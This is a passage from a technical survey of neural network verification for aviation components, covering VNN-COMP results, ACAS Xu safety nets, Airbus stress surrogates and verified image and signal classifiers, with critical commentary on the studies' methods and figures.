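VNN-COMP gives 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample, gives nothing for an undecided property, and deducts 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen and colleagues report that in 2025 NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third among the seven tools that finished.

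The main track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems. α,β-CROWN solved 94% of them, vibecheck 92%, PyRAT 79%, NeuralSAT 78% and NNV 59%. The top two combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card. Marabou did not compete in either year, so these results don't measure its performance.

The leading tools perform nearly equally well on small components. Seven tools solved all 62 problems for the Collins life estimators, and three solved all 186 for ACAS Xu, where proofs often took about two seconds. The first attempts to verify the ACAS Xu properties took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. For components like these, a tool's licence and the quality of its supplier's support may matter more than its ranking.

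Fewer tools are available if the property compares two runs of a network or two different networks. Only five of the 13 tools solved any of the ACAS Xu monotonicity problems, which need version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, and only four solved any in a related set called "isomorphic". α,β-CROWN and PyRAT solved problems in both sets.

A client should not expect to solve 94% of its own problems. Competing teams can tune their tools' settings to a benchmark, whereas a client starts with an unfamiliar network. Benchmark proposers also adapt their benchmarks to what verifiers can attempt. For example, they shrank the YOLO detector and gave the image transformers fewer layers. Other choices make the competition harder than ordinary work. For several image benchmarks, the proposers removed every problem that a simple bound could settle.

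In 2026, ACT, which finished tenth overall, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This could be a real advance, but the result needs an explanation before anyone relies on it. The benchmark's proposers had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not reveal when a verifier wrongly claims proofs.

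### Does verification stop at a few thousand neurons?

Levy and Perl (April 2026) argue in *Bounding the Black Box* that formal verification is NP-complete and therefore intractable for networks "exceeding a few thousand neurons". They recommend statistical testing instead.

The largest network in VNN-COMP, VGG-16, is a counterexample. It is an image classifier with 138 million parameters and, in its standard form, about 13.6 million ReLUs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of the network's properties, and three other tools each proved at least 15. The properties cover changes ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values.

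However, each VGG-16 proof covers only small changes to one image, so these proofs do not show that verification works on large networks in general. When only a few pixels vary slightly, most ReLU inputs keep the sign they had for the original image, so most of the 13.6 million ReLUs need no splitting. Proving a property for every image the network might receive would be a very different problem. The results below show that parameter count is a poor predictor of difficulty.

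| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 8 of 80 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 186 of 186 |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 70 of 200 |
| Collins life estimators | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 of 62 | 62 of 62 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 119 of 200 |
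| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |

PyRAT failed on most of the drone problems, which use the smallest network in the table, and solved most of the lattice problems, which use the largest. The drone problems cover whole regions of the drone's state and involve both its controller and its motion. The lattice networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so even SobolBox, which cannot prove anything, gave the right answer every time.

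Some of the local properties are extremely narrow. MetaRoom, a benchmark of indoor photographs, tests whether a classifier keeps its answer when the camera moves slightly. The best tools solved 99 of its 100 problems, but these involve movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025°, far less than a robot's camera shakes.

Many local problems also remain unsolved. For the competition, Kaulen drew 60 problems from his experiment with the six classifiers, deliberately including many that had taken a long time or timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them and PyRAT solved 16. In a benchmark of traffic sign classifiers with binary weights, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36 of 45 properties, and no tool proved any of the rest.

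Levy and Perl are therefore wrong about the size limit, though their statement is reasonable for the early SMT solvers they cite and for broad properties of large networks. On ACAS Xu networks, their statistical method estimated failure probabilities to within 1% of the exact values in under 16 minutes. But this may be too imprecise for aviation, where they note that a critical function must fail no more than once in $10^9$ hours. If the 1% is an absolute error, the method could not distinguish a network that meets this requirement from one that fails once in a thousand cases.

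Engineers can better judge whether verifying an embedded component is feasible by computing bounds for a few real properties and counting the ReLUs left undecided. The number of neurons is a poor measure of feasibility.

### The order of work

It makes sense to search for counterexamples first, because the search is fast and a single counterexample disproves the property. The usual method is *projected gradient descent*. It starts at a random input and repeatedly steps in the direction that moves the output fastest towards a violation, returning the input to the permitted set whenever a step takes it outside. Suppose the small network had to satisfy $y\le 1.5$. At (0.2, 0.1), both ReLUs are active and $y=2x_1$, so a search starting there increases $x_1$ until it reaches 1. At that point $y=2$, so (1, 0.1) is a counterexample.

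If the search starts at (−0.5, 0), both ReLUs output zero and small changes to the inputs have no effect, so the search gets stuck. Tools therefore restart from many random inputs. The problems in the transformer benchmark were filtered using 1,000 restarts per image.

If the search finds no counterexample to a property, the next step is to try to prove the property using bounds that are quick to compute. SuperSimple, which does little more than these two steps, found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. The share of proofs may be higher in ordinary use, because the competition leaves out many properties that are easy to prove. In a benchmark on malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150 problems.

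A complete search with a long time limit is worthwhile only for the properties that remain. The engineer should first try splitting the inputs if the component has only a few, or splitting the ReLUs if it processes images or long signals. Running several tools at this stage often works better than giving one tool more time, because different tools fail on different problems.

A failed search for counterexamples is not evidence that the property holds. The SoundnessBench benchmark contains counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient methods to find. SuperSimple found none of them, PyRAT found 7 and α,β-CROWN found 45. An engineer who ran only SuperSimple and took its failed searches as proof would have accepted dozens of false properties as true.

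If a property is still undecided when time runs out, the engineer can divide the input set and prove the property on as many pieces as possible. The engineer can then test more heavily or restrict the component's use on the pieces without a proof. If most pieces remain undecided, retraining the network to be easier to verify may take fewer resources than more computing, provided the product can tolerate the loss of accuracy.

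## Components with a few bounded inputs

Dividing the input set into regions works best for a component with only a few inputs, each with a known minimum and maximum. Engineers can then cover the whole permitted range and prove the property on each region, which shows that it holds for every permitted input. They can rarely obtain so strong a guarantee for other kinds of components.

Checking every region of the input space is still manageable with five inputs. If engineers divide each input's range into 50 parts, they get about 312 million regions, and at a millisecond per region one processor would need 87 hours to check them all. This approach is infeasible for a Collins life estimator, which has hundreds of inputs.

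### Limiting the error region by region

Collins Aerospace uses this kind of division to limit how wrong a network can be on inputs outside its training data. The procedure, which Clavière presented in November 2025, has four steps:

1. Divide the input space into regions.
2. For each region, write the property that the network's error stays below a chosen threshold at every point.
3. Try to prove each property with a verifier that uses abstract interpretation.
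4. Where the proof fails, sample or generate new data, divide the region more finely and return to step 2.

Heuristics guide the divisions so that the engineers generate as little new data as possible. The finished partition has large regions where the proof is easy and small ones where it is hard.

A verifier can bound the network's output over a region, but bounding its error is harder because the error also depends on the correct output, which the engineers know only at the points where they have computed or measured it. They therefore need to bound the correct output between those points. If a simple formula gives the correct output, they can bound it directly. Otherwise they have to assume a limit on how fast it changes.

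Suppose the correct output $g$ changes by at most $L$ when the input changes by 1, and every point of the region lies within a distance $r$ of a point $p$ where $g$ is known. If the network's output stays between $a$ and $b$ on the region, then

$$|N(x)-g(x)|\le\max\big(b-g(p),\;g(p)-a\big)+Lr.$$

For example, suppose a component has one input, a threshold of 0.1 and $L=2$, with $g(0.5)=0.30$. On the region from 0.47 to 0.53, the verifier bounds the network's output between 0.22 and 0.40. The formula gives an error bound of $0.10+0.06=0.16$, which exceeds the threshold, so the engineers divide the region into three equal pieces. On the middle piece, from 0.49 to 0.51, the network's output lies between 0.27 and 0.35, so the error is at most $0.05+0.02=0.07$ and the property holds on that piece. Checking the two outer pieces requires the values of $g$ at their midpoints, 0.48 and 0.52.

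The guarantee depends on $L$ being a true limit on how fast the correct output can change. If the output could change five times as fast, the error on the middle piece could be as high as 0.15. Some references have no such limit because they jump. An algorithm that recommends altitudes in whole thousands of feet jumps from one level to the next, and any region that contains a jump will fail, however small the region is. The engineers then have to find the jumps and accept either answer close to them.

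They also need a source of new reference values. A network that replaces an existing algorithm has one, because engineers can run the algorithm on any input. Recommended Cruise Level, the Collins altitude adviser, is one such network. For a bearing monitor, by contrast, engineers must run another bearing until it fails to get each new reference value.

A team can also bound the error rate statistically. If it draws 300,000 inputs at random from normal operation and finds no error above the threshold, it can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 inputs from the same source would produce one. This method needs no assumption about smoothness and works for any number of input variables. But it doesn't show where the failures are, and the bound no longer applies if the inputs change, for example because an airline starts flying new routes. The proof by regions holds for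 every input in the range, however often each one occurs. EASA has some reason to prefer the proof because, as Christensen and colleagues point out, the agency acknowledges in its concept paper that bounds from statistical learning theory are typically too loose for large networks.

Engineers can use the same refinement to check stability, which needs no reference values. MathWorks' *Verify and Deploy Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xu Neural Networks* does this with a mesh that adapts to the network. Cells that straddle the boundary between two advisories can never pass, so the cells left at the end show where those boundaries lie.

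### The ACAS Xu table and its networks

Researchers have studied ACAS Xu more than any other component, partly because it comes with a reference for every state on a grid. Its developers modelled an encounter between two aircraft as a series of decisions with partly random outcomes, then scored every advisory in every state using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible endings.

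The raw scores take up hundreds of gigabytes. The developers thinned out the horizontal part by a factor of about 180 to produce the 2 GB table, which an aircraft computer would need at least 4 GiB of memory to hold. Christensen and colleagues compare this with the 512 MB in recent flight management computers from GE Aerospace.

Forty-five networks replace the table, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs. Jia and Rinard (2021) explain in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* that the networks score every advisory, although the aircraft needs only the best one, because the system combines scores to allow for uncertainty in its measurements. During training, the developers penalised an error more heavily if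 it changed the advisory. The networks take 0.97 times as long to run as the table, according to Clavière's *Safety of NN Controlled Systems* (2020).

### The ten Reluplex properties

In 2017 Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the first SMT solver designed for deep neural networks, and tried it on early ACAS Xu networks using ten properties they wrote for the test. These include the limit on the "clear of conflict" score, the rule for an intruder directly ahead, and a requirement for "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left.

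The ninth property usually takes verifiers the longest. It concerns the network for a previous advisory of "weak right" and five seconds until loss of vertical separation. The inputs must satisfy these conditions:

- The intruder is 2,000 to 7,000 feet away.
- Its bearing is between 8° and 23° to one side of the nose.
- It is flying in the opposite direction, to within 0.6°.
- One's own speed is 100 to 150 feet per second, and the intruder's is at most 150.

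The network must then advise "strong left", reversing the turn it had already recommended.

Jia and Rinard describe the ten properties as a sanity check. The ninth illustrates why, since its conditions hold in only 60 of the 860,672 states on a grid they built for the five inputs, or about 0.007%. Other properties cover much larger regions but require less of the network. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues paraphrase one of the verified properties as an instruction not to alert when the intruder is distant and much slower. The formula only requires the score for "clear of conflict" to stay below 1,500 in such an encounter. It does not compare that score with the other four, so proving it does not establish which advisory the network would choose.

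The properties have been more useful as a benchmark for verifiers, whose running times on them have fallen from days to seconds. Jia and Rinard wrote in 2021 that the best verifier of the time could handle the first four properties within ten minutes per case but needed 1.7 hours for the seventh. They also noted that rounding errors occasionally made Reluplex report false counterexamples.

### Safety nets

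Even with faster verifiers, ten properties leave most of the table unchecked. To build a *safety net*, engineers check the network against the whole table and store the correct advisory wherever the check fails. In flight, the software returns the stored advisory if there is one for the current state and otherwise runs the network, so the combination agrees with the table even where the network alone does not.

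Damour and colleagues, including Clavière, introduced the idea in 2021. Christensen and colleagues describe how that study worked. The engineers divided the input space into boxes whose edges follow the values listed in the table, and for each box they tried to prove that every advisory the network could give was consistent with the table's. They first ran DeepPoly, which is fast, and then used two SMT solvers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes that DeepPoly left undecided. They put every box without a proof into the store, including boxes where the network may have been right.

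The study covered a small part of ACAS Xu. It fixed the aircraft's own speed at 438 feet per second, the intruder's at 414 and the time until loss of vertical separation at zero. That left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. The two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and their stores took up only 162 kB and 39 kB.

Christensen and colleagues give network sizes of 122 MB and 218 MB, which are hard to believe. The smaller network has 50 neurons per layer. At four bytes per weight, each layer takes about 10 kB, so 122 MB would correspond to some 12,000 layers. A wrong unit seems more likely, so the figures are not a reliable basis for comparing the two studies.

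Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) published the first open-source safety nets in 2026. They used two simplified systems, HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises changes of vertical speed. They trained networks of many shapes and found that three to five hidden layers with 50 to 100 neurons each worked best. They also trained small networks to output only the best advisory instead of all the scores, which cut the number of stored points at least tenfold. The sizes below are in MiB (1,048,576 bytes).

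| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Possible advisories | 5 | 9 |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points, all networks together | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the network is right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the store | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Total | 4.8 MiB | 222.8 MiB |

The HCAS safety net is about 860 times smaller than the 4 GiB ACAS Xu table, and the VCAS safety net is about 18 times smaller. This comparison overstates the saving because the ACAS Xu table covers a much larger system. HCAS, for instance, fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second. A fairer comparison is with a plain list of the best advisory at each of the same grid points. At one byte per point, the list would take 2.1 MiB for HCAS and 34.8 MiB for VCAS. Each list would be smaller than the corresponding safety net and give exactly the same advisories. Christensen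 and colleagues estimate that more compact storage would reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the VCAS list to about 17 MiB.

The method could save memory at full scale. Christensen and colleagues put the complete ACAS Xu at about 1.2 billion states for each combination of time and previous advisory, so a plain list would need 1.2 GB per combination. If a network were right at 99.65% of the points, the store would need entries only for the 4.2 million it got wrong. At 21 bytes each (five coordinates and an advisory), that is 88 MB, about 14 times smaller than the list. But forty such stores would need 3.5 GB, far more than the 512 MB available. Christensen and colleagues present their sizes as a demonstration of the method rather than an estimate for the real system.

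The safety nets run fast enough for ACAS X, which updates its advisory about once a second. They took 20 to 46 microseconds on a workstation processor. An aircraft computer is slower, but the update interval is more than 10,000 times as long as these running times.

With a safety net, a poor network needs a larger store than a good one, but the combination is just as correct. Christensen and colleagues argue that this meets several EASA objectives by construction, including the one on generalisation, because the remaining error is zero. That is true on the grid, but the system would still be subject to EASA's policy of initially refusing components at levels A and B, which could well exclude a system whose wrong advisory might cause a collision.

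### Between the grid points

In the German study, Christensen and colleagues checked the network only at grid points. Aircraft also encounter states between those points, where a network can be wrong even if it is right at the neighbouring points. Damour and colleagues proved agreement over continuous boxes, so their result covers every state inside a proved box.

Their software replaces each measured state with the nearest grid point before it reads the store or runs the network, so the network never runs between grid points. Jia and Rinard had proposed the same step in 2021 for networks with few inputs. If $q(x)$ is the grid point nearest to $x$, the component computes $N(q(x))$ instead of $N(x)$. Because $q$ has finitely many values, running the network on all of them determines whether any given property holds.

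With this step, the guarantee holds for every state in the range, but it now means that the safety net agrees with a table that rounds to the nearest point. The original table-based systems instead interpolate, blending the scores of the surrounding points. Rounding can cause large errors on a coarse grid. HCAS lists bearings 9° apart, so the software can misplace an intruder by up to 4.5°, which is about 785 feet sideways at 10,000 feet. If two neighbouring points have different advisories, a little sensor noise halfway between them could make the advisory flip back and forth.

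Neither kind of proof shows whether this matters in flight. Jia and Rinard rely on simulations by Julian and colleagues in which rounding to the nearest grid point gave effective advisories. MathWorks warns that choosing the wrong interpolation scheme can result in collisions. Both can be right, because a scheme that works on one grid may fail on a coarser one. A team that adopts rounding therefore needs simulations with its own grid. Christensen and colleagues leave extending their guarantee to continuous regions for future work.

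Rounding makes verification much faster. The owners of the original training data withheld it for regulatory reasons, so Jia and Rinard generated a table with modified open-source software and trained two networks on it. The larger has seven hidden layers of 100 neurons and gives the table's advisory at 98.54% of the grid points. ReluVal, a conventional verifier, took 171 seconds to check the ninth property on this network. Running the network on the 60 grid points relevant to that property took 0.002 seconds, and running it on the entire grid took 0.87 seconds on one processor core. At that speed, running a full-scale ACAS Xu network on all 1.2 billion of its states would take about 20 minutes. Rounding the inputs made the network only about 2% slower in operation.

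Engineers can also run every case with the deployed code on the target device, so the results include every rounding error the device makes. Rounding the inputs and running every case is probably the better choice for a component whose output is allowed to change in steps. Proofs over continuous regions suit components whose output has to vary smoothly, or whose input grid would be too large to run.

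### Airbus surrogate models

Airbus is also developing *surrogate models*, networks that replace slow engineering simulations by approximating their results. One predicts the stresses in an aircraft from the loads on it. Maintenance schedules currently assume that every aircraft in a fleet has had similar, fairly heavy use. With a fast stress estimate, an airline could base them on each aircraft's actual use. *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda et al., 2024) examines research prototypes of this network.

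The network is small, with two hidden layers of 165 neurons and about 77,000 weights, but it has 216 inputs. Halving the range of each input once would give about $10^{65}$ regions, so Airbus can't cover the whole input space and works on one recorded set of input values at a time.

The property lets every load vary by 5% in either direction. Each of the 81 predicted stresses $f_i$ must then stay within these limits:

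$$|f_i(x')-f_i(x)|\le\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |f_i(x)|\le 10,\\ 0.05\,|f_i(x)| & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

On a graph, the limits have a constant width around zero stress and widen on either side. The width is constant near zero because a 5% limit would allow almost no change there.

Airbus engineers used to check stability by sampling random points around each input, which was slow and left points unchecked. Ducoffe and colleagues replaced this with an attack by projected gradient descent, then CROWN bounds, then mixed-integer programming for the remaining cases. They ran the sequence on 1,000 test points for networks trained for 2 and 500 epochs.

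| | 2 passes | 500 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Disproved by the attack | 442 | 448 |
| Proved with CROWN bounds | 554 | 529 |
| Proved by mixed-integer programming | 4 | 23 |
| Time for all three steps | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time for mixed-integer programming alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

Verification gave a definite answer for every point, using a single Apple M2 Pro processor. The attack found every violation, so the slowest method only had to confirm a few proofs. The attack may not continue to find every violation, because counterexamples will become harder to find as Airbus makes the networks more stable. Longer training slowed the proofs without making the network more stable.

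Part of the failure rate of nearly 45% may come from the property itself. Almost all the violations occurred at stresses above 10, where the allowed change drops suddenly, from 1 at a stress of 9.9 to about 0.5 at 10.1.

A deeper problem is that even a perfect network can violate the property when loads oppose each other. Suppose a stress is the difference between two loads of 100 and 80. If the larger load rises by 5% and the smaller falls by 5%, the stress goes from 20 to $105-76=29$, a change of 45%. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits are worth investigating.

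Airbus has also tried to remove the instability through training. In a November 2024 talk, Ducoffe reported that most of the outputs were stable and that about 40% of them caused the instability. Airbus added disturbed examples to the training data. It also built verifier bounds into the training, with a separate network for each of the five worst outputs. This reduced the success rate of attacks by 5–10% compared with the earlier models. Airbus has released its verification sequence as an open-source library, Airobas. ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, presents it alongside decomon, the Airbus library that computes the CROWN bounds.

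Airbus is also interested in surrogates that estimate how much runway an aircraft needs to stop. Airobas includes one as a worked example, and *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk given at Airbus in France, uses them to explain abstract interpretation. Hypersafety properties, such as monotonicity, compare several runs of a network. All else being equal, an aircraft that lands faster should never get a shorter estimate, because an underestimate could send it off the end of the runway.

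Braking distance depends on a few quantities with known limits, such as speed and weight, so partitioning can work here, although it cannot for the stress network. Partitioning is useful even when the property does not hold everywhere. Suppose engineers divide the input range into 1,000 equal regions. The verifier proves that the estimate rises with speed throughout 960 of them and falls with speed throughout 25, but it cannot decide the other 15. The property therefore fails on at least 2.5% and at most 4% of the range. The engineers know which 40 regions are wrong or undecided, so they can retrain the network there or have the software use a conservative table instead.

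## Components that read images or long signals

Engineers can't cover the whole input range region by region when a component reads an image or a long signal. Even the smallest Collins life estimator has 400 inputs. Most of their range is readings that no sensor produces, and nobody can say what the right output for those would be.

Cofer arranged possible aviation uses of machine learning by complexity and criticality. He placed perception among the hardest to verify because the networks are large and their requirements are difficult to write. His 2023 proposal for first steps would have allowed small networks at any assurance level, up to A, if they read a few well-defined sensor values, but it explicitly excluded images.

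### One query for each recorded sample

For images and long signals, engineers take recorded inputs, define a set of variations around each one, and run one query per recording. The result is the share of recordings for which the verifier proved the property.

This share is a statistical estimate, even though the proof for each recording is exact. If the verifier proves the property for all of 20 randomly chosen recordings, the share among all possible recordings could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. Recordings are also rarely chosen at random. Consecutive frames from one flight look alike, so a thousand of them provide much less evidence than a thousand frames from different flights.

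The share of inputs for which a property has been proved also doesn't show whether the property holds for the next input the component receives. Checking that input would take a new query, which can run for minutes or hours, but a detector in flight has to produce its output immediately.

A proof's usefulness depends on the set of variations it covers. Some sets are so small that they contain no variation that could occur in service.

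### Small changes to every pixel

The simplest variation lets every pixel change slightly. Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, applied this variation to a Boeing network that recognises obstacles in front of an aircraft. The network reads a colour image of 255 by 255 pixels, or 195,075 values, and has roughly 100,000 neurons. Boeing trained it on ground vehicles and people and set a confidence threshold for each. If neither score reaches its threshold, the system reports an unknown object. Boeing tested this with pictures of aeroplanes, which it had left out of the training data. The thresholds gave a false alarm rate of 20% and an overall error rate of 30%.

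The team used Venus, a complete verifier that turns each property into a mixed-integer program. At first, Venus ran out of memory or time before it had finished building the program. The team rewrote that step to use the fact that each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a few neurons in the previous layer. They then checked 20 correctly classified images, with a limit of two hours each.

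| Largest change to any pixel value | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs in the first row took about 42 minutes each on average, but they cover very little. An ordinary camera stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If the network reads these on a scale from 0 to 1, neighbouring levels are about 0.004 apart, so a set that allows changes of up to 0.001 contains only one image that the camera could store, the original. Unless the preprocessing produces values between those levels, running the network once on each image would have established as much as the proofs. The last row allows changes of up to 0.01, or about two and a half levels, so its sets do include other images the camera could store, but Venus proved none of the cases in that row. In one of its counterexamples, the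 network classified a vehicle as an unknown object.

These results date from 2021, and verifiers have since handled much larger image networks. Comparing the allowed pixel change with the camera's step size is still worthwhile before attempting a proof. For example, the image transformer problems that Ladner and colleagues describe allow changes of 1/255, which is exactly one step.

The same study included a Boeing network with only eight inputs, and Venus decided every query about it in under a second. This network predicts whether an aircraft about to land at an airport without a control tower will collide with a vehicle on the ground. It reads the position, heading and speed of both, and the aircraft abandons the landing if the predicted probability exceeds 0.75. Venus doesn't support the sigmoid at the end of the network, so the researchers checked whether the sigmoid's input exceeds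 $\ln 3$ (about 1.10). This is equivalent to checking whether its output exceeds 0.75, because a sigmoid always increases.

The tests used 50 simulated encounters that ended in a collision and 50 that did not, all predicted correctly. Venus proved that the prediction was stable for all 50 safe encounters when every input could change by up to 1.5. It proved the same for 45 of the 50 collisions, and for 48 when the limit was 0.5. When only one input could change, by up to 1, changing the intruder's speed altered three predictions and changing each of the other inputs altered one.

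Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that some of these failures are correct answers, because a slower vehicle may miss the aircraft. The single limit of 1.5 on the size of the change is also hard to interpret, because position, heading and speed have different units, so it has no clear physical meaning unless the inputs have been rescaled. A separate limit for each input, based on the accuracy of its sensor, would be better.

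### A brighter fire

In the wildfire study at Elbit, Refaeli and colleagues chose variations that correspond to physical quantities. The airborne system searches for early-stage fires, which are far away and only slightly brighter than their surroundings. One network scans the infrared images and proposes suspicious regions. The software then cuts a 25-by-25-pixel square from the current frame and the matching square from an earlier frame. A second network, the classifier, compares the two squares and returns a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Elbit sets this threshold using flight recordings without fires so that false alarms stay below a required rate.

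The study verifies only the classifier, which has three convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 92,481 parameters. The backgrounds come from real flights, but a simulator adds the fire signal to the second square. Refaeli and colleagues describe the system as under consideration in one place and as already deployed in another, so its status is unclear.

The first property is the monotonicity check mentioned earlier, in which the score must not fall below its starting value as the fire gets brighter. For each recording, the team added a first layer with a single input, $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the fire signal:

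$$L(\alpha)=(b_1,\;b_2+\alpha t).$$

Here $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the two background squares and $t$ is the fire signal. The backgrounds become the layer's constants and the fire signal becomes its weights. The team computed the score at $\alpha=1$ in advance, then asked α,β-CROWN to prove that

$$f(L(\alpha))\ge f(L(1))\quad\text{for every }\alpha\text{ from 1 to 2},$$

where $f$ is the classifier. Out of 2,011 recordings, the verifier proved the property for 1,134 (56%) and found counterexamples for the other 877 (44%). A query took 226 seconds on average, using one processor.

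The 44% failure rate counts any drop in the score, however small, so it is not the rate at which the system would miss fires. If the threshold were 0.5, a score that fell from 0.97 to 0.96 would violate the property but still raise the alert. Refaeli and colleagues don't report how large the drops were or how many crossed the threshold. Replacing $f(L(1))$ with the threshold in the query would show how many did.

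Only $\alpha$ varies, so engineers could probably find most of the failures by running the classifier at a thousand values of $\alpha$. The verifier also covers the values in between, so it rules out failures in the remaining 1,134 recordings.

### A blurred fire

The second property is that a fire should raise the alert however the sensor blurs it, which is closer to what a user of the detector needs. A distant fire is smaller than one pixel, so its appearance depends mainly on the optics, which spread its energy over 5 by 5 pixels. Manufacturing tolerances make this spread differ slightly between sensors.

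Four quantities describe the patch: the fire's horizontal and vertical position within the central pixel, the amount of blur, and the intensity. The position can vary by half a pixel in each direction. Elbit keeps the ranges of blur and intensity confidential, so outsiders can't judge how demanding the property is. The team set the lowest intensity at a level the classifier had recognised in random simulations.

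A second trained network, with 18,521 parameters, approximates the sensor manufacturer's blur formula by turning the four quantities into 25 pixel values. A fixed layer adds these values to the middle of the background, and the classifier takes the resulting image as input. The property requires the score to stay at or above the threshold for every combination of the four quantities. Each query ran on a graphics card with a four-hour limit.

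| | Brighter fire | Blurred fire |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities that vary | 1 | 4 |
| Proved | 1,134 | 548 |
| Counterexample found | 877 | 212 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,251 |
| Average time for a proof | 237 s | 8,014 s |
| Average time for a counterexample | 212 s | 44 s |

Refaeli and colleagues give two figures for the number of blur queries. They mention 1,698 backgrounds when describing the experiment but 2,011 queries in the results, and the three outcomes add up to 2,011. Their overall average time of 2,188 seconds is misleading because it counts every undecided query as zero seconds. Counting the four hours that each of those queries used raises the average to about three hours and brings the total for the experiment to some 6,200 hours of graphics card time.

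Most queries ended without an answer, so the property could hold for anywhere from 27% to 89% of the recordings. A longer time limit would probably settle some of these queries, because the average proof took more than half of the four hours. Engineers could also split each of the four ranges into four parts before starting, which gives 256 smaller problems per recording. A recording that is undecided as a whole might then be proved for everything except the strongest blur.

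The 212 counterexamples are useful because the random simulations had suggested the lowest intensity was safe. Each consists of four numbers and a background, so an engineer can put the numbers into the manufacturer's original formula, run the classifier on the result and see whether the alert really fails.

The 548 proofs are harder to check because they depend on the imitation network, which nobody has verified. Its errors on test samples were smaller than the sensor's noise, and Refaeli and colleagues consider them negligible. But if a score is only just above the threshold, a small error in the patch could push it below. A stronger property would let each of the 25 pixel values vary by the imitation's largest possible error. Finding that error is also a verification problem, but a manageable one, because the imitation network has only four inputs and suits the region-by-region method.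 The researchers plan to verify the imitation network in future work.

The proofs also don't cover the first stage of the pipeline or the software that aligns the two frames. If the first network doesn't propose the region that contains the fire, the classifier never receives that region.

### Windows of sensor readings

EASA and Collins Aerospace used the Collins life estimator as the test case in their 2023 study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*. They checked the estimator's stability, robustness and intended behaviour with formal methods, and assessed the quality of its data with statistical methods. They wanted to find out which of EASA's certification objectives such methods could support, so they did not recommend a particular tool.

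Most of the estimator's properties concern variations on one recorded window of measurements. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes shifts of 5% to 20% from a recorded window for monotonicity. Collins also supplied a few "if-then" properties that are not tied to a recording. These require the estimated life to stay within an expected range whenever the inputs stay within certain ranges, and they get harder to prove as the input ranges widen.

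*Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment* describes a two-step method that uses abstract interpretation to look for proofs and simulation to look for violations. A property remains undecided only if neither step finds what it is looking for.

EASA's summary of the project gives no counts of proved and disproved properties. The main limitation it reports is that the tools' scalability and applicability need further development, particularly for models with many inputs. The tools have since improved enough to handle this estimator, and several solved every Collins problem in the 2026 competition.

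Those problems are narrow, however, because each robustness property disturbs at most 16 readings. There are about $10^{28}$ ways to choose 16 readings out of 400, so to cover them all, engineers have to let every reading vary at once, which makes the problem much harder. Asking which faults can occur is often more sensible. If one sensor drifts, all of its readings in the window shift together, so a single added quantity, like the fire's intensity, can describe the fault.

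Another difficulty arises when ordinary code transforms the signal before the network reads it. Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*, encountered this in a project by the electronics group Thales and KTH, a university in Stockholm. They studied software intended to run on a satellite and warn early of faults in its reaction wheels, the motor-driven disks that turn the satellite. The software looks for four types of fault, A to D, using measurements of each wheel's speed and friction.

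Ordinary code first estimates the friction over successive intervals and sorts the jumps from one estimate to the next into two histograms. Two networks then read the histograms, one to detect fault C and the other to detect fault D, and each grades its fault's urgency from 1 to 3. Each network has only ten hidden neurons, so Marabou could decide every query.

The engineers wanted to know how noise in the original signal would affect the network's answer, but no tool they knew of could analyse the code that produces the histograms. They made ten noisy copies of each recorded signal, computed a histogram for each copy, and noted the lowest and highest value in each bin. They then used Marabou to try to prove that the network gives the same answer for every histogram within those limits.

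The guarantee covers the histograms between the limits, but Longuet and colleagues acknowledge that some disturbed signals may give histograms outside the limits and that some histograms inside them may be impossible. They stopped at ten repetitions because further ones barely changed the limits and took much longer. Still, if bin values vary continuously, an eleventh random disturbance has a 2 in 11 chance, for each of the histogram's many bins, of giving a value outside the range of the first ten, even if only slightly.

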